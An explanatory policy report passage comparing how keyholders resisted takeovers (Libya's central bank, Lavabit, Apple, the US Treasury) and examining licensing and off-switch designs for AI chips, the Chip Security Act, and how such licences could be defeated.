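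By then Kabir was abroad. The United Nations says he left before the board entered the building, although Al-Monitor's *From Turkey, exiled Libyan Central Bank governor decries 'coup d'etat'* (2024) gives the date as 30 August. He went to Istanbul with other senior officials, including, Winer reports, the people needed to run the bank's systems. Kabir said they had fled threats from armed militias, and that militias sometimes abducted the children and relatives of bank staff to force the staff to go to work, according to Reuters' *Libya central bank governor, other bankers flee to avoid militias, FT says* (2024). Kabir is the only source for the claim about relatives, but the UN mission in Libya called for the bank's employees to be protected from threats and arbitrary arrests, so some pressure on them is likely.

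The board soon got the domestic systems working. Ghaffar had predicted that about 90% of the employees would return from 28 August, and on 2 September the board announced that business was back to normal. It said it had regained control of all the systems the previous management had disabled, according to Libya Al-Ahrar's *New CBL board says it has restored all systems and is working*. The board had an interest in saying so, but ten days later Kabir admitted in an interview that his rivals controlled internal payments, including salaries. "The employees have returned and the systems are working," he said in Reuters' *Libya still cut off from foreign banks, ousted central banker says* (2024).

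### What the building, the codes and recognition each gave

The building was of little use on the first day because nobody there could make payments with the computers inside. It became more useful when the staff came back, because people who know a system and have physical access to it can often reset or rebuild it without the old passwords. Nobody has explained publicly how the board gained control of the systems. It may have rebuilt them or obtained the codes from somebody. It is also unclear how many employees came back willingly.

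Kabir's codes delayed the new board by at least eight days, if the board's announcement is accurate, and by at most 18, since he had conceded the point by then. The delay also hurt the public, because the Libyan state employed about 2.4 million people in a population of 7 million, and salaries made up roughly two thirds of what the central bank paid out. Ghaffar used this against Kabir, asking how an argument could justify blocking people's salaries. A keyholder who refuses to operate something everyone needs will soon face pressure even from people who dislike the usurper.

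The building and the codes did not give the board normal access to the international financial system. Oil buyers pay in dollars into an account in New York, so much of Libya's income depends on banks that no Libyan militia can reach. Norland had warned before the takeover that replacing Kabir by force could cut the country off from financial markets. American and international banks wanted to know who was legitimately in charge of the central bank. By the end of August, they were reassessing their relationships with it and had in some cases paused transactions, according to the State Department's statement in Libya Herald's *U.S. calls for steps to maintain the credibility of the CBL* (2024).

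Kabir went further and said that more than 30 major institutions had suspended all dealings, leaving the board with no access to money abroad. The board denied that foreign banks were refusing to deal with it, and said it had granted letters of credit (bank guarantees for imports) in dollars and euros. Only Kabir gave the figure of 30, and he hoped to get his job back. But the United Nations, which had less at stake, later concluded that the international banking system had "largely halted transactions with Libya".

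Having the right codes would not have solved this problem. By early September the board reportedly had both the building and the SWIFT codes, but Al Majalla's *Banks not bullets* still described its foreign relationships as unlikely to recover without an internationally agreed settlement. A foreign bank can refuse a correctly formatted instruction, much as the browser makers refused DigiNotar's certificates.

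On 26 September, after talks run by the UN mission, delegates from the two chambers agreed on a new governor, Naji Issa, who had been a department director at the bank. All 108 members present in the eastern parliament voted for him, and he took office on 1 October. Oil production had returned to its previous level by mid-October. The United Nations estimated that the lost production cost about $1.4 billion. Food prices had also risen.

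It is hard to say how much of this the foreign banks achieved. The oil shutdown was also putting pressure on Tripoli and might have forced a settlement by itself. The settlement gave Kabir's opponents part of what they wanted, since he never returned to his post, but the people who had seized the building did not keep the governorship.

Recognition also did not make the bank independent. Plamenac and colleagues describe Issa's appointment as a compromise between Haftar's forces and the armed groups in Tripoli, and say that nobody could have completed it without their consent. Plamenac and colleagues also expected armed groups to gain even more control over the bank. The foreign banks needed a governor whom both chambers accepted, and were in no position to ask what had persuaded them to accept him.

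However, outsiders can attach conditions to their cooperation. According to AGBI's opinion article *Fed crackdown puts Libya's economic future in jeopardy* (January 2025), the US Federal Reserve threatened to restrict dollar dealings with the central bank and the Libyan Foreign Bank unless an independent firm audited them. If so, the Federal Reserve still had influence over how the central bank used its dollars months after the dispute over the governor had ended.

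### Lavabit is ordered to hand over its key

In Libya, people disagreed about who had the right to appoint the governor. Where courts function, a government may be able to get what it wants through a lawful order, and a keyholder who refuses would then be breaking the law. Three American disputes show how this works. None was a seizure of power, but an officeholder who intended one could try to use the same legal instruments.

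Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, a small email company. In June 2013 the US government obtained an order to collect data about the communications of one customer, presumably Edward Snowden, who had just leaked National Security Agency documents. Lavabit encrypted its connections, so the government demanded the private key. That key protected all 400,000 customers, as Just Security explains, and anyone who had it could have read any of their traffic as it passed.

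The government argued that a court had authorised the surveillance of one account, that encryption did not exempt a company from such orders, and that the government's equipment would keep only the data it was entitled to. In its appeal brief, in Justia's *In re: Under Seal*, Lavabit argued that no statute allowed the government to seize private keys, and that taking a key to everyone's messages to investigate one person violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

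Levison first handed over the key as 11 pages of tiny print. The government complained that the FBI would have to type in 2,560 characters without a mistake, according to Techdirt's *Lavabit Tried Giving The Feds Its SSL Key In 11 Pages*. The court ordered him to supply a usable electronic copy and fined him $5,000 a day until he did. He gave up the key in early August, about six weeks after the first order, and closed the company.

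In April 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty on procedural grounds. According to Homan and Kincaid (2013), in *United States v. Lavabit*, the judges thought Levison's single-sentence objection to surrendering the key was too little to preserve the argument for appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether the government may compel a company to hand over its keys.

GoDaddy, the outside company that had issued Lavabit's certificates, revoked them in October 2013, after Levison disclosed publicly that the FBI had a copy of the private key. GoDaddy said that industry rules required it to revoke a certificate once it learned that somebody else had the key, according to Schwartz (2013), in *GoDaddy Cancels Lavabit's Crypto Key*. The revocation came about two months after the handover. The court had kept the case secret until then, so GoDaddy had not known that the FBI had the key.

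Levison was the only keyholder and did not help willingly, so this was a seizure, although a lawful one. The fine was enough to make him comply without physical threats. Closing the company prevented the government from using the key on his customers' future messages, but also ended their email service. An official in charge of a public key could not normally make that choice.

### Apple is ordered to write and sign software

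In 2016, the US government asked Apple to use a key rather than hand it over. The FBI had an iPhone that belonged to the employer of Syed Farook, one of two people who had killed 14 others in San Bernardino, California. The FBI did not know the passcode, and the phone imposed growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

If the passcode had four digits, a computer could have tried all 10,000 possibilities quickly without the phone's limit on guesses and the delays between them. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that removed both. Software written by the FBI wouldn't have worked, because an iPhone runs only operating software that Apple has signed. (The firmware on an AI chip would have similar protection.) On 16 February a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to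 carry out their decisions.

The Justice Department described the request as modest. It concerned one phone in a terrorism case, and the phone's owner had agreed to the search. Apple could restrict the software to that phone and keep it on its own premises. The department said Apple could help, had designed the lock, and should not be able to put evidence beyond the reach of a valid warrant.

Apple replied that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company create software that weakens its own products. It warned that once such a tool existed, other prosecutors would ask for it, and criminals or foreign governments might obtain it or demand something similar. Apple also argued that code is speech, so the order would force it to express something it disagreed with. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

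In March the Justice Department said that if Apple would rather not do the work, the government could ask for the phone's source code and Apple's private signing key instead. It cited the Lavabit case in support, but never formally requested the code or the key. A company that refuses to sign one piece of software may therefore risk having to surrender a key that can sign anything, which gives it a reason to comply with the smaller request.

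The courts never settled the matter. In late February, a New York judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drug case, finding that the All Writs Act did not authorise such an order. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into Farook's phone. A week later it said it had got in, and the California judge cancelled her order. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit had been slow to look for another way in, and that an outside company it worked with had been close to a solution while the government was still telling the court it needed Apple.

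In the dispute, compelling Apple might also have meant compelling individual engineers. Before the case ended, The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers might refuse to do the work or resign. A judge can fine a company until it complies, but would find it much harder to make a particular engineer write good code. Apple might have had to find replacements with the same rare knowledge, which takes longer than issuing a new smart card. Refusals would have hindered the writing of the software more than the signing, which would have required far fewer people.

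### Access to the US Treasury's payment systems

The Treasury dispute of 2025 was about control of a payment system that already worked. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury, makes most of the federal government's payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. Other agencies decide whom to pay and certify that each payment is proper, and the bureau then sends the money.

David Lebryk, the senior civil servant responsible for the bureau, had kept his job under presidents of both parties. In January 2025 staff connected with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that President Trump had just created, asked for access to the payment systems. According to press reports, Lebryk resisted, and the new administration put him on leave. On 31 January he announced his retirement. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, approved access at about the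 same time, and within a week the Treasury had assigned Lebryk's duties to Tom Krause, the software executive leading the DOGE team there.

Treasury officials later described the access in sworn statements. Marko Elez, a member of Krause's team, was supposed to be able to read data but not change it. The bureau said it had mistakenly given him permission on 5 February to make changes in one of the payment systems. It discovered the error the next day, the same day he resigned, and its first review found no sign that he had altered anything.

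The government argued that the president had ordered the Treasury to modernise outdated technology, and that the secretary could legally choose who did the work. Krause and Elez were Treasury employees, their access was meant to be read-only, and better controls could reduce fraud and mistaken payments, which cost the government many billions of dollars a year. In its view, a court that reserved the systems for career staff would interfere with an elected president's authority over his own administration.

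Nineteen states sued, saying that the Treasury had given new people access to systems containing bank details and social security numbers without enough vetting or training, and that the administration might use the access to block payments Congress had approved. The concern about blocked payments had some basis, because Treasury officials acknowledged in court that part of the team's work was to help carry out the president's pause on foreign aid. The government answered that the agencies, not the Treasury team, would decide which payments to stop.

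On 8 February a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the new staff from the systems. Two weeks later another judge, Jeannette Vargas, kept much of that restriction in place. She found that the Treasury had probably acted unlawfully by granting access hastily and without properly considering the risks, but she did not rule that political appointees could never have access. In April and May she relaxed her order as the Treasury trained and vetted the people concerned. In Washington, a judge rejected a request for a similar order from unions and a retirees' group because they had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm.

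Lebryk's objection held for days at most. Whatever the merits of his case, he had no legal power to keep the secretary out, and once he left, the secretary could replace him. The technicians who set up the accounts were following instructions from their own department. The court's restriction lasted longer because the secretary couldn't dismiss the judge, but it required someone to sue first and Treasury officials to obey the order.

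### Why some refusals last longer than others

The four disputes differ in who could replace the keyholder, how long the refusal lasted, whether it was lawful, and whether outsiders could reject the result.

| Case | Who could replace or compel the keyholder | How long the refusal held | Whether refusing was lawful | Who outside could reject the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | The Presidential Council, whose authority others disputed | 8 to 18 days for domestic payments | Disputed | Foreign banks |
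| Lavabit | A court, through fines | About six weeks | No, once the court had ordered the handover | GoDaddy, after the case became public |
| Apple | A court, acting on the company | About six weeks, until the government withdrew | Never finally decided | Nobody, though higher courts could have overturned the order |
| US Treasury | The Treasury secretary | Days | Lebryk could object or leave, but could not block access | Federal courts |

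Who appoints the keyholders seems to matter more than how many there are. If the law requires two bodies to agree on an appointment, a usurper has to control both. In Libya that rule didn't physically stop the Presidential Council from installing its own board, but it gave foreign banks a simple reason to doubt the board's authority. Without the rule, a decree from the recognised head of state might have satisfied the banks. Rules that protect keyholders from dismissal work in a similar way, provided the usurper can't enrol extra keyholders alongside them.

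Replacing cards slowly would give objectors more time, but an organisation needs to act quickly when a card is stolen. It can do both by cancelling a card at once and waiting several weeks before the new one works. A usurper in charge of the organisation could still cancel everybody's cards and stop all signing. However, his own appointees could not sign anything until the wait ended, unless he could also change the rule that imposes it.

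A legal right to refuse matters both to the keyholder and to everyone whose help the keyholder needs. Levison faced a daily fine, and his bank or landlord would have had no reason to side with him against a court. An official with a legal right to withhold a signature could stay in the job, ask a court for protection and tell colleagues that they may refuse too. Without that right, an official can only resign, which suits a usurper who wants the post vacant. The resignation may still serve as a warning, as Lebryk's did for the states that sued.

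The most lasting check in these cases is an outside party that must accept the result, because it remains in place when the keyholder is replaced. But it has to know what has happened, be free to refuse, and be able to withstand the consequences of refusing. A secrecy order kept GoDaddy uninformed for two months. GoDaddy was also an American company, so the government that had compelled Levison could have tried to compel it too. In the Libyan case, the foreign banks were beyond the reach of both governments and lost little by waiting, while ordinary Libyans paid more for food. A bank that depended on Libyan business for most of its income might have accepted the new board's instructions much sooner.

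## How a licence on an AI chip would work

Under a chip licensing system, an AI chip would not work without a valid licence. No general operating licence of this kind is in force, so a company that owns ten thousand AI chips can run them until they wear out. The United States requires export licences for selling advanced chips to some countries, but these are legal documents. Chips smuggled without one still work, though the smuggler may go to prison.

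Researchers have published several designs. The simplest needs only new firmware on chips that already exist. The more secure ones need new hardware.

### A licence checked by firmware

The licences in the opening scene come from Petrie's 2024 firmware design. It develops an idea called "offline licensing", which Onni Aarne and colleagues had proposed earlier that year, as had a RAND Corporation team under Gabriel Kulp. The licensing is offline because a chip can check a licence without an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could bring the licences in on a memory stick.

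Each licence is a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles, which are ticks of the chip's internal clock. The owner can read the file but can't raise the allowance without invalidating the regulator's signature.

When someone switches the chip on, the following happens:

1. The chip checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and that the version is no older than a minimum recorded in permanent memory. Without the check on age, an owner could reinstall old firmware that had no licensing in it.
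2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. The device number must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computing.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number, adds the allowance to a meter, and works normally.
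5. The meter falls as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The device number ties each licence to one chip, and the licence number lets that chip use it only once. A chip that has used licence 42 will reject it and any licence with a lower number. Owners therefore have to load their licences in order, because loading 44 before 43 makes 43 unusable.

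Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip spends running. They don't show what the chip is working on, so a day of cancer research uses up the same allowance as a day of weapons design. This keeps the firmware simple. It is probably simpler than the limits that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, put on some graphics cards in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency mining, because those limits had to detect mining.

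The regulator therefore has to make any judgement about purpose before it signs a licence. An owner would send the regulator a list of device numbers, by email or through a website, and the regulator could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. Once the regulator had signed the licences, the manufacturer's existing servers could distribute them.

### How long a licence lasts

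Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, and how long that lasts depends on the speed of the clock. At an assumed 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the sum is

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

which is 6.8 days, or about a week. After the first day the meter would still show about 85% of the allowance. A slower chip would get longer from the same licence, about eleven and a half days at 1 gigahertz.

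If each licence lasted 6.8 days, a data centre with ten thousand chips would need nearly 1,500 licences a day, too many for an official to study one by one. Officials would probably approve a list of chips for a month or a quarter, and a server connected to the regulator's security module would then request the signatures automatically.

The chip's memory also limits how short a licence can be. The chip has to record each used licence somewhere the owner cannot erase. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but nobody can restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them left. If a chip had a hundred and burned one per licence, 6.8-day licences would use them all in less than two years. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days.

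Long licences have their own drawbacks. If a regulator stopped issuing them, the chips would keep running for longer. And in the basic design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off, so a power cut on the second day of an 18-day licence would mean losing more than two weeks of permitted use.

Petrie describes an alternative for chips without suitable memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. The signed reply can't be reused at the next start because the random data will have changed, but this means somebody has to contact the regulator every time a chip restarts.

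### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this random-number method into the chip's circuits. In the firmware design, one piece of software does all the checking, so an attacker who gets past it can use the whole chip. The 2025 design spreads the checking over thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work.

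One block might be at a junction where data go left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. The block directs the data only while it has permission. When its permission runs out, the chip's calculations produce wrong results or none. Since the chip needs nearly all its junctions, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks, one at a time, without damaging the circuits beside them.

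Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number from electrical noise, and the chip's owner passes this number to the authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries. The authoriser signs the number and sends back the signature. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero.

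The random number does the work of both the device number and the licence number in the firmware design, because a signed reply fits only the request it answers. It has 128 binary digits, which makes accidental repeats extremely unlikely. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. The authoriser would sign about 36 trillion licences. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10²⁵. (Petrie's own calculation lists 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give a tenth as many licences, but the chance is negligible either way.)

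The blocks would take up little of the chip. Nearly all of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, so the blocks would add 0.5% to its transistor count.

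That sum is correct, but the blocks have drawbacks beyond the transistors they use. Petrie accepts that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that faulty blocks could stop a legitimate owner's chip. The blocks also have to send their random numbers out of the building, which may worry the owners of data centres that deliberately have no outside connection.

The number of signatures would also be enormous, since ten thousand chips with ten thousand blocks each need 100 million every time they renew.

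The public key that the blocks check against is part of the chip's wiring, so nobody, not even the manufacturer, can replace it by installing new firmware. However, a regulator whose private key was stolen could not put a new public key on chips already in use unless the designers had built in a spare. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

He also recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, in case somebody finds a flaw in one. One kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret binary digits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. To renew its permission, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authoriser replies with the digits at those positions. A hundred such replies, roughly enough for monthly renewals over five years with some restarts, would reveal at most half of the secret. Somebody who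 had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 digits. That could take 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, which would last about a year if the block allows one attempt a second.

### Why permission has to expire

Petrie rejects letting chips run freely until they receive an emergency stop signal, because nobody can reliably get a signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, disconnected from the internet and shielded from radio. An owner who wanted to keep computing would only have to keep the signal from arriving.

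If a chip's licence expires unless renewed, isolating the chip eventually disables it, because new licences cannot reach it. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle on some trains that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. When DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates, lost control of its signing, browser makers had to send every user an update to stop their browsers trusting it. A chip regulator would only have to stop signing new licences, and the chips would stop working when their current ones expired.

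The same property makes the system fragile for honest users. If the regulator's computers fail or somebody cuts a cable, a hospital's chips stop along with everyone else's. Petrie therefore suggests that licences last for some days, so that people have time to restore the connection or deliver licences by satellite link or on a storage device.

But a usurper could use those days too. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed in about three days, so a one-week licence issued the day before it began would have outlasted it. Owners might also save up licences while the regulator was still issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie's firmware design has each chip sign a report showing that it has used its earlier licences before the regulator issues more.

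### Rules about the work itself

The licences described so far switch a whole chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes also controlling what the chip does. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would monitor the AI chip's work and enforce rules about it, such as a cap on the amount of computing used to train a single model. An enclosure around the hardware would respond to tampering, much as a security module erases its keys when somebody drills into the case.

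The rules can be updated after the chips have been sold, so a government or a group of countries would not need to foresee every danger. A regulator could forbid only very large training runs, without restricting hospitals. But a usurper who could sign an update could allow his own projects and block everyone else's. With a plain on/off licence he could favour his own chips, but could not control what other licensed owners computed.

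Petrie suggests that off-switches could eventually do some of this too. A licence might permit only a particular model or an approved type of work, and the blocks could keep a signed record of what the chip computed.

### How soon the designs could be ready

In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a first version of the licensing firmware in three months and a more robust one in six, and that the firmware could be on chips within a year. He called the estimate rough because the details of the chips are not public. Nvidia's public description of the H100 mentions signed firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions, so Petrie inferred that the chip already had the essential parts. The description did not make clear how much permanent memory was free for recording licences.

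No manufacturer is known to have released such firmware since then. This may have more to do with the lack of a law requiring it than with the engineering. Chips already sold would be harder to cover, because somebody has to install the update on them. Petrie suggests making the update compulsory or, failing that, making future purchases easier to approve for owners who install it. An owner who planned to misuse the chips would have little interest in the update or the reward.

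New hardware would take longer. Petrie's 2024 paper estimated that a hardware version of offline licensing would take two to four years. The 2025 paper adds that new chips would then take more years to replace the old ones. It cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock from a certain date, unlocked chips would make up half of the total after ten months and an eighth after two and a half years. They would still provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips did on the starting date. The guarantee processor would face the same delays because it also needs new hardware.

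### Checking where a chip is

The US Congress has been working on location verification, which people easily confuse with licensing. Location verification is meant to show whether an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be, or whether smugglers have taken it to China.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method also assumes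 that only the chip has the private key that signs the answer.

A chip that fails such a test keeps computing. Somebody has to notice the failure and then send an inspector or refuse to sell the owner any more chips. The usurper's ten thousand chips in the opening scene would pass, since they are in the building where they are supposed to be.

Location checks and licences both need a reliable identity for each chip, firmware that the owner can't alter, and a list of who has which chips. A country that had introduced location checks would therefore have less to build if it later decided on licences, but it would still have to add the meter and the halt.

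### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, assuming Congress provides the money.

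In June Huizenga filed a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, a common route for measures that might not otherwise get a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move between buyers abroad. The mechanism need not be on the chip. It could be regular inspections, statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or signals exchanged with a server at a known place.

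The amendment explicitly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a feature that disables chips outside a permitted area, or physical changes to the hardware. It also does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, the department could require a report, but the chip would keep running.

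The June text avoids ordering kill switches but doesn't ban them, and the amendment leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a draft of the bill as going further by prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

The commerce secretary could also waive the requirements on the grounds that they put American companies at too great a disadvantage and conflicted with national security. The secretary would first have to consult three other cabinet members and give Congress 30 days' notice. All four officials serve under the president, so the requirements would only weakly constrain a president who wanted to drop them.

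The deadlines in the Chip Security Act have become longer since the bill first appeared. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compared the original text with the version the committee passed. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, suspects lobbying by the chip industry.

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
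| Rule on reporting diverted chips or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | The department must | The department may, within 2 years of the assessment |

Under the later text, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until four years after the bill became law, if ever. Rehman also objects that the inspections are only "periodic", which would let a dishonest owner prepare for them. The June amendment has the same main deadlines, but it says that the final rule "may include" a duty to report suspected diversion, whereas the committee's text said that it "includes" one.

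On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills that his committee's members wanted in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. They do not describe the requirements in detail, so these may differ from those in the June amendment.

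The licences in the December bill are legal permits. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which means using them over the internet from another location, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. A company that gave a customer access without a licence would be breaking the law, but its chips would still run the customer's work.

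### Whether tracking is feasible

The chip industry has opposed compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has also questioned the need for them, saying that smuggled chips are "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that prototypes already run on H100 chips and that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also objects to the trade associations' demand that the technology be validated at "global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, arguing that nobody will deploy it globally until a law requires it. That objection is fair, but a prototype running on cooperative owners' chips doesn't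 show how well the checks would work against smugglers trying to fool them.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. This account comes only from a supporter of the bill, and it concerns tracking chips, not licensing them.

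Nvidia's own products partly support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that Nvidia said in November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the software to prove where their chips are. Nvidia can hardly consider this infeasible if it requires customers to do it, although the software may be easier to deceive than a system designed to catch smugglers.

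Checking a chip's location by signal seems more cost-effective than inspections. According to Bot Mutiny, a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that it would be the most cost-effective of the options in the bill. MIT Technology Review also called it the hardest to get around.

Foster has long wanted to do more than track chips. In an earlier interview with Reuters, he described a bill that would track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a proper licence, but the Chip Security Act included only the tracking. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced AI chips would need a licence to operate and that licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

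## What it would take to defeat a chip licence

If a law like the one Foster plans required AI chips to have working licences, someone who wanted to run chips without permission could target the regulator's signing key, the manufacturer's firmware key, licences the regulator has already signed, or the chips themselves. A usurper may not need to attack any of these, because the designs assume whoever signs the licences is honest.

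### The key that signs licences

A thief who cuts open a chip that uses Petrie's main off-switch design will find no secret that helps to forge a licence, because the chip contains only the regulator's public key. The private key is in the regulator's security module, so the thief has one target instead of thousands of chips. Petrie acknowledges that someone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences and "completely bypass the off-switch mechanism".

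Using the key without permission may be easier than copying it, because the design needs so many signatures. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block received two licences a day, the authoriser would sign about 230,000 licences a second. The key would have to be active all the time, with a server requesting signatures automatically. An intruder on that server could get licences without any official's help, as DigiNotar's intruder got certificates, but would have to keep that access to renew them.

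Some of the extra blocks that Petrie recommends each share their own secret binary digits with the authoriser. Reading the digits from one block doesn't unlock the others, but the authoriser needs a copy of them all. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 such blocks each and 10,000 digits per block, the list would take up 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If a chip had both kinds of block, a thief would need the list as well as the private key, though this helps less if the authoriser keeps both in the same building.

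A saboteur might prefer to destroy the key. If no copy survived, every chip that relied on it would stop for good once its current licence ran out. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that a thief could try to steal.

### The key that signs firmware

In the firmware design, someone could also defeat the licence with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so anyone who can use the manufacturer's key could sign a version that contains their own public key instead or omits the licence check. Requiring five officials to approve each licence therefore adds little protection if one engineer can sign new firmware.

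Outsiders can't easily tell how many people at a manufacturer would have to cooperate to defeat a licence, since little about chip security is public. A thief might not need anyone's help, and the chief executive might only need to give an order. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a regulator could renew the licences while the chip producer administers them. That would save the regulator work, but it would also put both the licensing system and the firmware key within reach of one company's staff.

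A manufacturer that accidentally releases flawed firmware can cause a similar problem. It can publish a corrected version and ask owners to block the old one, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can ignore the request. Petrie warns that such chips could remain vulnerable indefinitely.

Off-switch blocks avoid this problem because their public key is in the wiring. The guarantee processor, a second processor that would enforce rules on an AI chip's work, is more exposed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this processor could block the chip unless the owner installs updates at regular intervals, such as every three months. These updates would repair flaws, but they would also give whoever signs them four chances a year to change what every chip will do.

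### Two failures at Nvidia

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers do with chips they have bought. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limit that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency ether, hoping miners would leave the cards for gamers. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia said a secure handshake between the card, its firmware and its driver (the software a computer uses to operate the card) would keep users from removing the limit.

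In March Nvidia itself accidentally removed much of the limit. It gave developers a test driver that lacked part of the necessary code, and the card accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not recall the copies, and that the driver had no expiry date. Some checks still worked, and the driver was for Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux.

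Nobody had stolen a key or won over an employee. A rule against installing old versions would not have helped, because the faulty driver was newer than earlier ones. The comparison with chip licences isn't exact, since the licence check would be in the firmware, which a manufacturer could release less often and test more thoroughly than a driver. But the mining limit lasted only a few weeks before the company that wanted it released the faulty driver.

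In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's corporate network, according to TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware*. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) reports that Nvidia confirmed the theft of employee passwords and some proprietary information. The group then published two of the certificates Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other programs, and criminals began signing malware with them.

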